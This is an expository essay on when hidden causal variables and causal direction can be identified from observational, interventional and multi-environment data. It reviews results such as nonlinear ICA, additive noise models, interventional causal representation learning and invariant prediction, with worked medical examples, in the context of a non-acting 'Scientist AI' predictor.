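Suppose measurements depend on two independent hidden factors, z₁ for infection and z₂ for an autoimmune flare, both normal with variance 1. Define u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent and normal with variance 1, and any weighted sum of the z's can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the u's. If the measurements are linear mixtures of the factors, with or without added noise, they therefore cannot show which pair is the real one. Rotating the factors by any angle gives another pair that fits the measurements equally well.

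Ni points out that a rotation, unlike relabelling or rescaling, can change which factors affect which measurements. A test that responds only to infection depends on z₁ alone in the original description, but on both u₁ and u₂ in the rotated one. An antibiotic that lowers z₁ also changes both u₁ and u₂.

Recovering independent factors from mixtures of them is called independent component analysis. It works for linear mixtures if at most one factor is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it fails for nonlinear mixtures in general, and Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for unsupervised methods that try to separate the factors behind images and other data.

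A simple construction shows why. Two independent standard normal factors, plotted against each other, form a round cloud of points. Rotating each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, like stirring coffee, leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged. The new coordinates are therefore also independent standard normal factors, but each is a complicated blend of the old ones. The same construction works for non-Gaussian factors, because a nonlinear mixing function can stretch each of them into a normal one before the rotation and stretch it back afterwards.

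In causal representation learning, observational data also leave both the arrows and the variables undetermined. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) see "no hope" of recovering the variables and graph from a single observational dataset if the mechanisms and the mixing function are unrestricted. They describe an alternative model that always fits the data, in which the hidden variables are the noise terms of the causal model. Since the noise terms are independent, the graph has no arrows, and the mixing function incorporates the causal mechanisms.

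In the medical model, this alternative replaces inflammation with N₂, the part of a patient's inflammation that does not come from infection. A predictor that used N₂ would forecast the records perfectly. But if a drug removed inflammation whatever its source, the predictor would underestimate the drug's effect on infected patients, because setting N₂ to zero leaves the inflammation due to infection in place.

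### Assumptions about mechanisms

Researchers get around these results by restricting the models they consider. In 2006, Shimizu and colleagues used one of the best-known restrictions, that effects are linear and noise is not Gaussian, to recover a complete causal graph from observational data.

Suppose the model in which A causes B keeps its equations, but A and N₂ are each +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin. The means, variances and covariance stay the same, and B is now −2, 0 or 2. A backward model of the same records sets A equal to B/2 plus noise, which has to be 0 when B is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when B is 0. This noise is uncorrelated with B but depends on it, so the backward model cannot have independent noise. Ni explains that the test works whenever the noise terms are not Gaussian, because of a theorem that if two sums of independent terms are themselves independent, any term that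 appears in both must be Gaussian.

The test assumes that noise is added independently of the cause. Without that assumption, a model in which B causes A can match the records exactly. In this model, B takes the values −2, 0 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A is −1 when B is −2, +1 when B is 2, and either value with equal probability when B is 0. More generally, Ni notes that with categorical variables and unrestricted mechanisms, both causal directions always fit.

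The Scientist AI's prior gives every causal model some probability, including this one, and the records cannot lower this model's odds relative to the forward model. Assumptions such as independent added noise can therefore affect the predictor only through the prior, by giving more weight to models that satisfy them.

Hidden common causes and measurement errors also make the test unreliable, and nearly Gaussian noise carries little information about causal direction in a finite sample. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (2025) addresses hidden common causes using higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that go beyond variance and covariance and are zero for Gaussian data. Dai and colleagues (2026), whose work Ni reviews, determined which linear non-Gaussian models remain indistinguishable when the models may include any arrangement of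 hidden variables and feedback. Their method recovers a class of equivalent models rather than a single model.

Peters and Bühlmann showed in 2014 that a linear graph is identifiable even with Gaussian noise if all its noise terms have the same variance. In the original example, the noise variances are 1 and 1 if A causes B, and 2 and 1/2 if B causes A. The assumption therefore implies that inflammation causes poor sleep. But suppose the hospital had measured poor sleep in units twice as large, which halves every value of B. The noise variances are now 1 and 1/4 if A causes B, and 1/2 and 1/2 if B causes A, so the same assumption implies that poor sleep causes inflammation. An investigator who relies on equal variances needs a reason to favor one set of units.

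Nonlinear mechanisms can also help identify the direction of causation. If an effect is a nonlinear function of its cause plus independent noise, the reverse relation usually can't take the same form, as Hoyer and colleagues showed in 2008. This test can fail if the records omit an intermediate step, because two additive-noise mechanisms in sequence need not look like a single one.

Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024) extended this idea to hidden variables in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*. They showed that if the mechanisms are nonlinear with additive Gaussian noise, and the observations are linear mixtures of the hidden variables, then each hidden variable is identifiable up to a blend with variables upstream of it in the graph. If infection causes inflammation and both are hidden, a learner can recover infection up to scale, but inflammation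 only as inflammation + k × infection, with k unknown. The data cannot determine k because adding k × infection to a nonlinear function of infection gives another nonlinear function of infection and leaves the noise unchanged. A different linear mixture then produces the same observations.

Less can be recovered about hidden variables at the same level of the graph, such as two separate effects of one infection. Their Gaussian noise terms can be mixed by a rotation, and Welch and colleagues proved that no method can undo this mixing under their assumptions.

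In their simulations with four hidden variables in a chain, the method recovered the noise terms almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.999, when it had exact derivatives of the data's log density. When it had to estimate those derivatives from samples, as it would in practice, the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.45, and increasing the sample from 1,000 to 50,000 did not steadily improve them.

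Linear mixing is a strong assumption, and weakening it is difficult. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) finds that additive noise is enough to undo nonlinear distortions that affect each hidden variable separately, at least for variables that have causes of their own. Additive noise does not guarantee a unique answer under general nonlinear mixing. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* allows general mixing but needs data from changing environments.

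Polynomial mixing lies between these cases. Ahuja and colleagues showed in 2023 that if the observations are polynomial functions of the hidden variables, a learner that also uses polynomials can recover the variables up to an affine map. An affine map can shift, rescale and combine variables but cannot transform them nonlinearly. This result rules out the coffee-cup construction, but a variable that is 40% infection and 60% inflammation remains a possible solution. A doctor's notes are also unlikely to be a polynomial function of the patient's condition.

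### Assumptions about measurements, time and simplicity

Medical records usually contain several measurements of the same thing, which can be informative if the learner knows that some measurements depend on only one hidden variable. Suppose four tests respond to inflammation with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with independent noise, and inflammation has variance 1. The covariance of any two tests is then the product of their strengths. The covariance of tests 1 and 2 times that of tests 3 and 4 is 2 × 12 = 24, and the covariance of tests 1 and 3 times that of tests 2 and 4 is 3 × 8 = 24. Researchers call this equality a tetrad constraint, and it can hold even though every test correlates with every other. If stress also affected tests 1 and 2 and added 1 to their covariance, the first product would be 3 × 12 = 36 and the equality would fail.

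Restrictions on measurement can also prevent blending. Ni reports a 2023 theorem by Kong and colleagues about hierarchies of hidden variables. It assumes that each hidden variable has at least two "pure children", which are variables that depend directly on it and on no other hidden variable. Under some further conditions, a learner can then recover every hidden variable separately, up to an invertible change of scale. But pure children may be rare in medicine. Fever depends on infection as well as inflammation, and a doctor's note depends on the patient, the doctor and how busy the ward was.

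Semantic anchoring uses multiple measurements in a similar way. The statement that a patient's knee was inflamed on 3 March may have to explain a scan, a blood test and notes by three people. This works well if the sources make independent errors. If two of those people copied their notes from the third, the agreement between the notes is mainly evidence of what the third person wrote.

The order of events also provides information. Bengio and colleagues restrict their causal models so that a cause cannot have a later date than its effect. If B describes Monday night's sleep and A describes inflammation on Tuesday, then A did not cause B, and setting A would not change B. But time order doesn't determine how do(B = 5) would affect A. If B caused A, the mean of A would rise to 2.5. The hidden common cause H could also have come before both, in which case the mean of A would stay at 0.

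The dates must also be right. A blood test on Tuesday may reflect inflammation that began on Sunday, so the order of entries in a record can differ from the order of events. The Scientist AI's statements can include their own dates, which helps, but the predictor may still have to infer when an unrecorded condition began.

The last resort is to prefer the simpler model. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that falls exponentially with a model's description length. Suppose the model in which A causes B is three bits shorter than the reverse in the predictor's language, and each extra bit halves the prior probability. The odds are then 8 to 1 in favor of A causing B, and the predicted mean of A after do(B = 5) is 2.5/9, or about 0.28, which a million more records would not change.

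The first model looked simpler because its numbers were 1, 1 and 1, while the second model's were 2, 1/2 and 1/2. If sleep is measured in the larger units, the numbers are 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for the first model and 1/2, 1 and 1/2 for the second, and it is no longer obvious which is shorter. This sort of arbitrariness is normally harmless in the theory of description length. As Emadi notes, changing the programming language alters the length of the shortest description by no more than a constant. Data usually outweigh that constant, but here they don't favour either model, so the choice depends on the constant alone. For Emadi's lamps, a preference for short descriptions would favour very simple wirings, such as no wires at all, and would almost certainly be wrong if somebody had chosen the wiring at random.

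Simplicity is a stronger reason to prefer a model when a single hidden fact replaces many separate explanations. Bengio and colleagues expect a model in which a compound really has some property to give a shorter account of what hundreds of people wrote about it than a model that treats each report separately. They present this as a premise to test. The argument gives a good reason to include the fact among the hidden variables, but a much weaker reason to choose between two models that both include it and disagree about its effects.

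They also require the dataset to become more informative as it grows, until it contains everything that observable statements could reveal about the true causal model. Meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee that the true model will win, because the observable statements may leave the models of sleep and inflammation tied if nobody ever sets B.

### When a leftover ambiguity matters

Some ties are harmless, like the one between a person's mass in kilograms and in pounds, because nobody can change one without the other. Even so, two models that differ only in which mass is the cause disagree about what happens when one is set to a new value. Suppose someone weighs 70 kilograms, or 154 pounds. If the mass in kilograms causes the mass in pounds, setting the first to 80 makes the second 176. If the causation runs the other way, the same operation leaves the mass in pounds at 154, and the person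 has two incompatible masses. The models can differ like this because Bengio and colleagues' framework does not build in logical constraints, such as the definition of a pound.

The disagreement would matter if the variables were the readings on a scale with two displays. The readings might match as perfectly as the masses do, but if a technician tampers with one display, whether the other changes depends on how the scale calculates the two readings. Similarly, a thermometer's reading may track a patient's temperature closely, but warming the thermometer on a radiator does not give the patient a fever.

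Whether an ambiguity matters therefore depends on the question. It is harmless if all the models that fit give the same answer, or if they differ only about changes that could never happen. The tie between A and B matters a great deal to a doctor considering sleeping pills as a treatment for inflammation, but not to someone forecasting inflammation from a sleep questionnaire.

A single probability does not show whether it comes from such a tie. The predictor's 39% for the statement that A would exceed 2 looks the same as a 39% based on a well-understood disease that worsens in 39 of 100 patients. But a Scientist AI accepts a context with each question, so a user could ask twice, first assuming that inflammation causes poor sleep and then assuming the reverse. Answers of 2% and 76% would reveal the tie, if the user or the Explainer thought to ask about the direction of causation.

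## Using interventions and changing environments to fix hidden variables

The records in the last section all came from one unchanging process. Suppose we add records from a bad flu season, when the severity of infection varies much more from patient to patient but patients' bodies respond to infection as they did before. Only one mechanism has changed, so comparing the two sets of records can show which hidden variable that mechanism controls, even though nobody measured the variable or caused the change deliberately.

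### How a single change reveals a variable

Let Z₁ be infection and Z₂ inflammation, both hidden:

- Z₁ := N₁
- Z₂ := Z₁ + N₂

The noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density for a patient with values z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−½[z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)²]). Each mechanism contributes one squared term to the bracket, which expands to 2z₁² − 2z₁z₂ + z₂². The coefficients give the inverse covariance matrix [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], written row by row, with the −2 split equally between the two off-diagonal entries.

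In the flu season the variance of Z₁ rises to 4, so z₁²/4 replaces z₁² and the inverse covariance matrix becomes [[1.25, −1], [−1, 1]]. Only the top left entry changes, falling by 0.75. The difference between the two matrices has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row, here (1, 0), which picks out Z₁. The covariance matrix is less helpful because all its entries change, from [[1, 1], [1, 2]] to [[4, 4], [4, 5]].

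Suppose a trial sets inflammation at random, with variance 1, regardless of the patient's infection. The term z₂² replaces (z₂ − z₁)², and the inverse covariance matrix becomes [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. The difference from the original is [[−1, 1], [1, 0]], which has rank two because neither row is a multiple of the other. The trial removes a term that involves both variables and adds one that involves only inflammation.

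A learner doesn't see Z₁ and Z₂ directly. Suppose it sees two blood test results, X₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and X₂ = Z₁ + 2Z₂, but doesn't know these formulas. During the flu season, all four entries of the tests' inverse covariance matrix change, by [[−3, 1.5], [1.5, −0.75]]. This difference still has rank one, and each row is a multiple of (2, −1). The learner can conclude that the change affected 2X₁ − X₂, which equals Z₁. It has recovered infection, apart from the scale, without knowing how either test responds to it.

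The learner can then recover inflammation from the trial data. Infection had no influence on inflammation in the trial, so the learner needs a combination of the tests that is uncorrelated with 2X₁ − X₂ in that data. The only such combination, up to a multiple, is X₂ − X₁, which equals Z₂. From the rank of the trial's difference, the learner can tell that the variable the trial changed normally has a hidden cause, so the arrow runs from infection to inflammation.

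### Four theorems

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*. They assume that the hidden variables affect one another linearly and without loops, and that the measurements are a fixed linear mixture from which the hidden values could in principle be recovered. The learner has data from the undisturbed system and from a perfect intervention on each hidden variable. A perfect intervention removes the influence of all the variable's causes, although the new value can still be random. These data determine the hidden variables, the graph, the strengths of the effects and which variable each intervention changed, up to numbering and scale.

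The proof uses only covariances, so it covers normally distributed variables, which observational data can determine only up to a rotation. The learner does not need to know in advance how many hidden variables there are or which dataset is undisturbed.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows the hidden variables to affect one another in any way, even in loops, and the mixing to be polynomial. Without interventions, as the last section explained, the learner may still recover linear blends of infection and inflammation instead of the variables themselves. The paper adds a dataset in which a do-intervention holds one hidden variable constant while the others still vary in every direction. The learner looks for a variable that is constant throughout that dataset. If infection is held constant, any blend that contains some inflammation will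 vary from patient to patient, so only infection itself qualifies, up to a shift and a change of scale. One such dataset for each hidden variable is enough to identify them all.

The nonlinear case works similarly, with densities in place of matrices. For example, two trials could draw each patient's inflammation at random from a normal distribution with variance 1, with mean 0 in the first trial and mean 1 in the second. The mechanisms for all other variables and the distortion from the mixing are the same in both trials, so they cancel when a patient record's probability density in the second trial is divided by its density in the first. The resulting ratio is exp(z − ½), where z is the patient's inflammation. Its logarithm is therefore z − ½, however complicated the mixing.

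Von Kügelgen and colleagues use such ratios to prove a theorem for any known number of hidden variables. The mechanisms can take any smooth form, and the mixing can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse, provided it is the same in every dataset. The theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each variable. The two datasets from interventions on the same variable must be labelled as a pair, but the variable doesn't have to be identified, and no undisturbed data is needed. The theorem also assumes faithfulness, densities that are positive everywhere, and a ratio between the paired distributions that always rises or always falls. For two hidden variables, undisturbed data and one perfect intervention on each are enough, unless the original and altered mechanisms are finely tuned to each other.

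*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to know in advance which interventions target the same variable. The algorithm uses undisturbed data and two batches of datasets, and each batch includes one perfect intervention on every variable. It tries every matching between the batches, and only the correct one satisfies all the constraints. With eight hidden variables, there are 40,320 matchings. The theorem does not require faithfulness.

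| Work | Mechanisms and mixing | Data required | What remains free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Both linear | Undisturbed data and one perfect intervention per variable | Numbering and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any mechanisms, polynomial mixing | Undisturbed data and one do-intervention per variable | Numbering, scale and zero point |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth mechanisms and mixing | Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | Numbering and any smooth, invertible rescaling |
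| Varıcı and colleagues | Any smooth mechanisms and mixing | Undisturbed data and two perfect interventions per variable, in unknown pairs | Numbering and any smooth, invertible rescaling |

The rescaling in the last two rows can be nonlinear, so a learner might end up with an exponential function of inflammation instead of inflammation itself. More interventions would not help, because von Kügelgen and colleagues show that for any intervention on the true variables, there is an intervention on the same number of renumbered and rescaled variables that produces the same observations.

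This makes it meaningless to ask what happens when inflammation falls by two units, unless something else fixes the units. But a doctor could ask what would happen to one patient's fever if their inflammation fell to another patient's level, and the answer would be the same on every scale. Some comparisons of causal strength also don't depend on the scale. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measure the influence of one variable on another by how much the joint distribution changes when the arrow between them is cut and the effect receives a random value of the cause instead, and they prove that rescaling doesn't change this measure.

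All four theorems assume unlimited data. In simulations by Varıcı and colleagues with eight hidden variables, the method got about 1.5 arrows wrong when given exact derivatives of the log densities, and 10 to 12 wrong when it had to estimate those derivatives from 300 samples. The true graphs had 14 arrows on average, so a method that drew no arrows would have done only slightly worse.

### Missing, imperfect and overlapping interventions

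If the flu season were the only change, the learner could recover infection but not inflammation. Its second hidden variable could equally well be N₂, the part of inflammation that does not come from infection. Infection and N₂ are independent, and a model with no arrow between them fits both the ordinary records and those from the flu season.

Squires and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner needs an intervention on each of the d hidden variables. When the variables are observed, d − 1 interventions are enough. A trial that changed only inflammation would at least show the direction of the arrow, because the difference would have rank two. But their preliminary calculations suggest that the trial would leave the strengths of the effects and the mixing undetermined.

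Imperfect interventions cause a similar problem. Suppose a stressful year raises the variance of N₂ to 4 but leaves the effect of infection on inflammation unchanged. The term (z₂ − z₁)² is divided by 4, so the difference has rank one and reveals Z₂ − Z₁, which is N₂. The model with infection and N₂ as independent hidden variables still fits the data from both the stressful year and the flu season.

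A drug might instead halve the effect of infection on inflammation, so that Z₂ := ½Z₁ + N₂. This rules out N₂ as an independent variable whose mechanism alone changes, but the learner could still replace inflammation with Z₂ + kZ₁ for any k. The replacement would fit both datasets, with a coefficient on infection of 1 + k in the ordinary records and ½ + k under the drug. If the learner wrongly assumed that the drug cut the link completely, it would choose k = −½ and mistake Z₂ − ½Z₁ for inflammation.

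Squires and colleagues show that, in the linear case, one imperfect intervention on each variable is still enough to determine which variables are upstream of which, provided each intervention does more than change the variance. These interventions may not determine which effects are direct. For example, if infection raises fever both directly and through inflammation, a model without the direct arrow from infection to fever can fit the same data.

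Nonlinearity can help. Ahuja and colleagues show that an imperfect intervention can be enough if the range of values the variable can take no longer depends on the other variables. For example, patients with severe infections might still tend to have more inflammation, but every level of inflammation would be possible at every level of infection. Varıcı and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhang and colleagues that needs only one imperfect intervention per variable when the mechanisms are nonlinear and the mixing is polynomial.

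The four theorems also assume that each intervention changes only one variable. A learner can partly check this in the linear case, since changing one mechanism replaces one squared term with another, producing a difference of rank one or two. A higher rank shows that at least two mechanisms changed. In simulations, Squires and colleagues distinguished interventions with one target from those with two far better than chance. But the test can miss some cases. If infection and an autoimmune flare are independent, a drug that changes the variance of both also produces a difference of rank two.

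Two 2026 papers from the first section, *Beyond identifiability* and *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, do without this assumption.

### Changes that nobody made

The theorems' conditions involve only distributions and the mechanisms they share, not who or what caused a change. If the variance of infection rises to 4, the inverse covariance matrix is the same whether a flu season or an experimenter caused the rise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention climate and time as possible sources of different environments.

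Ahuja and colleagues note that their theorem can also apply when no mechanism has changed and someone has only selected ordinary observations in which a hidden variable has a certain value, such as images with the same background colour. Records from a ward that admits only patients without an infection might therefore help a learner find the variable for infection. But they would not show what happens when a drug removes an infection, because patients who never had one may differ in other ways from patients who were cured.

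Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, are particularly interested in changes that nobody controls precisely. They assume the variables are observed, and they look for the direct causes of one of them, the target. The target's relation to its direct causes stays the same in every environment as long as nothing changes the target's own mechanism, but its relation to other variables may change.

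This distinguishes the two models that fit equally well in the last section, one in which inflammation (A) causes poor sleep (B) and one in which poor sleep causes inflammation. Suppose the first model is true, and the variance of inflammation is 1 in the original hospital and 4 in a second one.

| Prediction | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| B from A: slope | 1 | 1 |
| B from A: variance of the error | 1 | 1 |
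| A from B: slope | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A from B: variance of the error | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The method of Peters and colleagues tries every set of candidate causes and keeps the sets that predict the target in the same way in every environment. It reports only the variables that appear in all of those sets. Here it would identify inflammation as a cause of poor sleep. If the two hospitals were identical, even the empty set would pass, and the method would identify no causes. Grouping the records badly may hide the differences the method relies on, but it does not undermine the guarantee against identifying false causes. The main version assumes that no hidden common cause affects the target.

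A Scientist AI would need a further assumption to reach the same conclusion. If every mechanism may differ between hospitals, both models still fit perfectly. But the model in which inflammation causes poor sleep needs only one new number for the second hospital, the variance of inflammation, while the reverse model needs three: the variance of poor sleep, its effect on inflammation, and the variance of the remaining noise. If each new number takes ten bits to describe, a prior that halves with every extra bit shifts the odds toward the true model by a factor of about a million, and by the same factor again for each further hospital of this kind.

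Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) uses changing environments to find hidden variables. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume the learner observes an auxiliary variable along with each record, such as the time, a class label, or text that accompanies an image. For medical records it might be the hospital. The hidden components must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and their distributions must depend on it.

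To recover the components, a system learns to distinguish real pairs of a record and its hospital from pairs with shuffled hospitals. This is an ordinary prediction task and requires no action. For n components, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 values of the auxiliary variable, with sufficiently different effects on the components, so ten components would require at least 21 hospitals. The system can then recover each component up to an invertible rescaling, even if the mixing is nonlinear. Hospitals that differ only in the means and variances of normally distributed components are not different enough.

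The independence assumption is a serious limitation for causal variables. Infection and inflammation are correlated within each hospital because infection causes inflammation. If the hospitals differ only in the noise terms, the independent components are infection and N₂, so the method would recover N₂ instead of inflammation.

### A test that uses two patients from each hospital

*Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) gives a different account of why changing environments reveal causal direction. A sequence of records is exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability. De Finetti proved in his original theorem that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a hidden parameter, such as a hospital's infection rate, were drawn at random first and each record were then drawn independently using that parameter.

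The causal version concerns pairs of variables, such as a patient's symptom X and a doctor's diagnosis Y. It adds the condition that once the symptoms of some patients are known, another patient's symptom gives no further information about those patients' diagnoses. The data then have two independent hidden parameters, one for how common the symptom is and one for how doctors diagnose patients with and without it. Guo and colleagues treat this as a precise statement of the idea that knowing one causal mechanism gives no information about another.

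The theorem leads to a test of causal direction. Suppose that in half of all hospitals 20% of patients have the symptom, and in the other half 80% do. Doctors everywhere diagnose the disease in 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. We then pick two patients from the same hospital without knowing which type it is.

If the first patient has the symptom, the chance that a doctor diagnoses them is 90%, whether or not the second patient has the symptom. But given that a doctor diagnosed the first patient, the chance that they have the symptom is about 94% if the second patient was also diagnosed and about 83% if not, because the second diagnosis is evidence that the symptom is common in that hospital. This asymmetry shows that the symptom causes the diagnosis. If all hospitals were alike, information about the second patient would not change either probability, and we could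 not use this test to determine the direction of causation.

The test needs only two patients from each hospital, but it needs many hospitals. In simulations with two variables, Guo and colleagues used between 100 and 4,000 environments, and accuracy approached 100% as the number grew. They used 10,000 environments for graphs with three variables and 100,000 for those with four. The United States has only about 6,000 hospitals, although a learner might be able to treat separate wards or years as different environments.

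The test also assumes no hidden common causes and mechanisms that vary independently across environments. The second assumption could easily fail in medicine. If doctors diagnose a disease more readily where its symptoms are common, one patient's symptom carries information about how a doctor will diagnose another. The test could then reject the correct direction.

### Whether natural variation is good enough

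Von Kügelgen and colleagues motivate their focus on single interventions with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that when a distribution changes, usually only a few of its causal mechanisms have changed. This is plausible for a faulty batch of a drug, but much less plausible for a pandemic, which changes how many people are infected, who goes to hospital, what doctors prescribe and which tests they order. Even changes made in a laboratory may affect more than one mechanism. Squires and colleagues give the example of exposing cells to small molecules, and they don't expect every molecule to affect only one.

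A learner can partly check the hypothesis. In the linear case, each changed mechanism adds at most two to the rank of the difference between two inverse covariance matrices. If the difference between two hospitals' matrices has rank nine, at least five mechanisms differ, and the learner could look for a more similar pair of hospitals. But estimating the rank takes a lot of data. Squires and colleagues used between one million and 100 million samples when they simulated a model based on real lung cancer cells, while the real dataset had 90,000 cells.

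The learner must also be able to tell the environments apart. Pooling equal numbers of records from the two hospitals in the sleep example gives variances of 2.5 for inflammation and 3.5 for poor sleep, with a covariance of 2.5. Linear models with either causal direction can reproduce these figures. Medical records usually include a date and the hospital's name, and the Scientist AI design keeps the source and time of each communication act, so many environments would be labeled. Other boundaries, such as the day a ward began following a new guideline, are harder to see.

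Changes in measurement may be a more common problem. The theorems require the hidden variables to produce the observations in the same way everywhere, but hospitals buy different equipment and doctors adopt new terms. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting the first blood test, X₁, in units half as large, which doubles every value. The inverse covariance matrix of the two tests changes from [[13, −8], [−8, 5]] to [[3.25, −4], [−4, 5]]. The difference has rank two, so a learner that isn't told about the new units could misclassify the change as an intervention on a hidden variable.

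The hardest condition for natural variation to meet is probably that an intervention must be perfect. Flu seasons, new guidelines and differences between regions typically make a variable higher, lower or more variable, or change how strongly its causes affect it. They seldom cut it off from its causes altogether, as a lottery does by design. A learner may not be able to tell from the data alone whether an intervention was perfect. The drug that halved the effect of infection looked exactly like a perfect intervention on Z₂ − ½Z₁, so a learner with only that dataset and the ordinary records would need other evidence that the link had been cut, such as a report of how doctors decided who got the drug.

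## Learning from experiments that other people ran

Critics of the Scientist AI have argued that there are strong theoretical reasons to think a system cannot understand the world without acting in it. A correlation can have several causal explanations, and they say a system needs either causal assumptions or actions of its own to tell them apart. Without either, in their view, it could only index causal knowledge that people have already written down.

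The objection is right that observation alone can leave causal models tied, but data from someone else's intervention can break the tie. For example, the two models of inflammation (A) and poor sleep (B) fit one hospital's records equally well. Suppose a researcher sets one volunteer's B to 5, measures A, and writes down that it was 0. If inflammation causes poor sleep, A still has mean 0 and variance 1, so 0 is the likeliest value. If poor sleep causes inflammation, A has mean 2.5 and variance 1/2, so 0 is about 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. The probability density of this result is about 366 times as high under the first model as under the second. Anyone who trusts the note should shift their odds toward the first model by that factor, just as the researcher should.

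This reply works only where such notes exist. Someone must have run the experiment, described it well enough, and shared the result. The result must also hold for the patients in question.

### What a passive reader needs from a record

People record their experiments in several forms. A reader needs to learn from each record what the experimenter changed, how, and what to compare the result with.

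| Record | Target | Procedure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial dataset | The treatment each patient received | How the trial assigned patients to treatments | Outcomes in the control group |
| Laboratory log | The setting or ingredient someone changed | The new value and the time of the change | Readings from before the change, or from an untouched sample |
| Demonstration | Each action the expert took | What the expert knew when choosing it | What followed other actions |
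| Written report | A description of what the authors changed | A description of their method | The baseline or control group they used |

A reader does not always need the first item. Some theorems show that the target of an unlabelled intervention can sometimes be recovered from the data. Lampinen and colleagues also cite work by Faria and colleagues in which a neural network inferred causal relations from data that did not mark the interventions.

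A missing description of the procedure is harder to make up for. Suppose a researcher's notes cover many volunteers, all with B = 5, and their A scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and variance 1/2. If the researcher set B, this is strong evidence that poor sleep causes inflammation. If the researcher recruited people who already slept that badly, it is no evidence, because both models predict those scores. A reader who thinks the two procedures equally likely can never exceed odds of 2 to 1, however many volunteers there are, because the rival model predicts the scores equally well if nobody set B. In general, if the reader gives probability u to the possibility that nobody set B, the limit is 1/u. A sentence explaining how the volunteers came to have a score of 5 could therefore be more informative than data from thousands more volunteers.

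Demonstrations often leave out the expert's reasons for acting. A doctor may choose a drug because a patient looks pale, and if nobody recorded the paleness, the drug will seem to cause whatever happens to pale patients. Lampinen and colleagues quote a conclusion by Ortega and colleagues that, in general, a system trained only on expert demonstrations cannot imitate the expert when it is put to use. Demonstrations are more useful when the expert follows a fixed routine or writes down their reasons.

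Bengio and colleagues also suggest training the predictor on interventional statements, written with do( ), that come from sampled parts of causal models. The predictor could learn from these how interventions work, but not which causal model is true, because the statements come from the models and not from the world.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues tested how much a system could learn about experimenting from passive data. Each episode used a new causal graph over five variables, A to E, with new effect strengths. An expert program first set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observed the effects on the others. It then used the results to choose the intervention that would make one particular variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the expert's actions.

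The training data covered 1,277 graph structures, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. At test time, the network had to maximise E in new graphs where the best method was to intervene on D or on a variable that acted through D. It earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value of E or choosing the variable most correlated with E. When trained on only 428 structures, the network did less well on new graphs, and with 195 it did poorly.

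A second task had ten variables, five of which mattered in any one episode, and the network received a cue showing which five. It learned to intervene once on each of those five and leave the others alone, even for combinations it had never seen an experiment on.

Another set of tasks used objects that differed in color, shape and texture, where a hidden rule determined which feature earned a reward. In one version, the rewarded object in the training data was always unique in all three, so without explanations the data could not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict English explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. A mistaken explanation would presumably have led them to choose by the wrong feature.

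Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four example games in which the rewarded feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then experiment and find the right answer when the third feature was rewarded, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

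All these systems learned passively, but they relied on being able to intervene at test time. When the researchers removed the exploration phase from the five-variable task, the networks did much worse. Letting them watch the undisturbed variables instead helped, but they still did far worse than when they could intervene. A predictor that never acts cannot explore a new causal graph by intervening, so the experiment doesn't show that it could do what these networks did.

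A person could run experiments for the predictor. The expert in the five-variable task intervened on every variable in order, so anyone could do the same and give the predictor the results. The test-time comparison included only intervening and watching an undisturbed system, not reading a log of someone else's interventions.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared people who chose their own tests with people who each watched one experimenter's tests and outcomes. Participants had to work out which of four objects were "nexioms", which could switch on a machine, and whether one nexiom was enough or all were needed together. When all were needed, 69% of the experimenters identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers.

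Both groups started with the same 32 possible hypotheses and saw the same evidence, so the gap must come from how people use evidence they didn't choose. A predictor that matched its Bayesian target would have no such gap, although a real predictor might. A third group proposed tests but saw the outcomes of other people's tests, and only 12% of them identified the right objects. Badly kept logs may cause a similar problem, since an outcome attached to the wrong test can be worse than no outcome.

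### The causal parrots argument

A more basic objection is that a system trained on human text only repeats what people have said about causes. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) start from the causal hierarchy theorem, which seems to imply that no amount of observational data could enable a language model to answer causal questions. They think a model might still be able to answer them, because its training data may contain written statements of the causal assumptions that the theorem requires.

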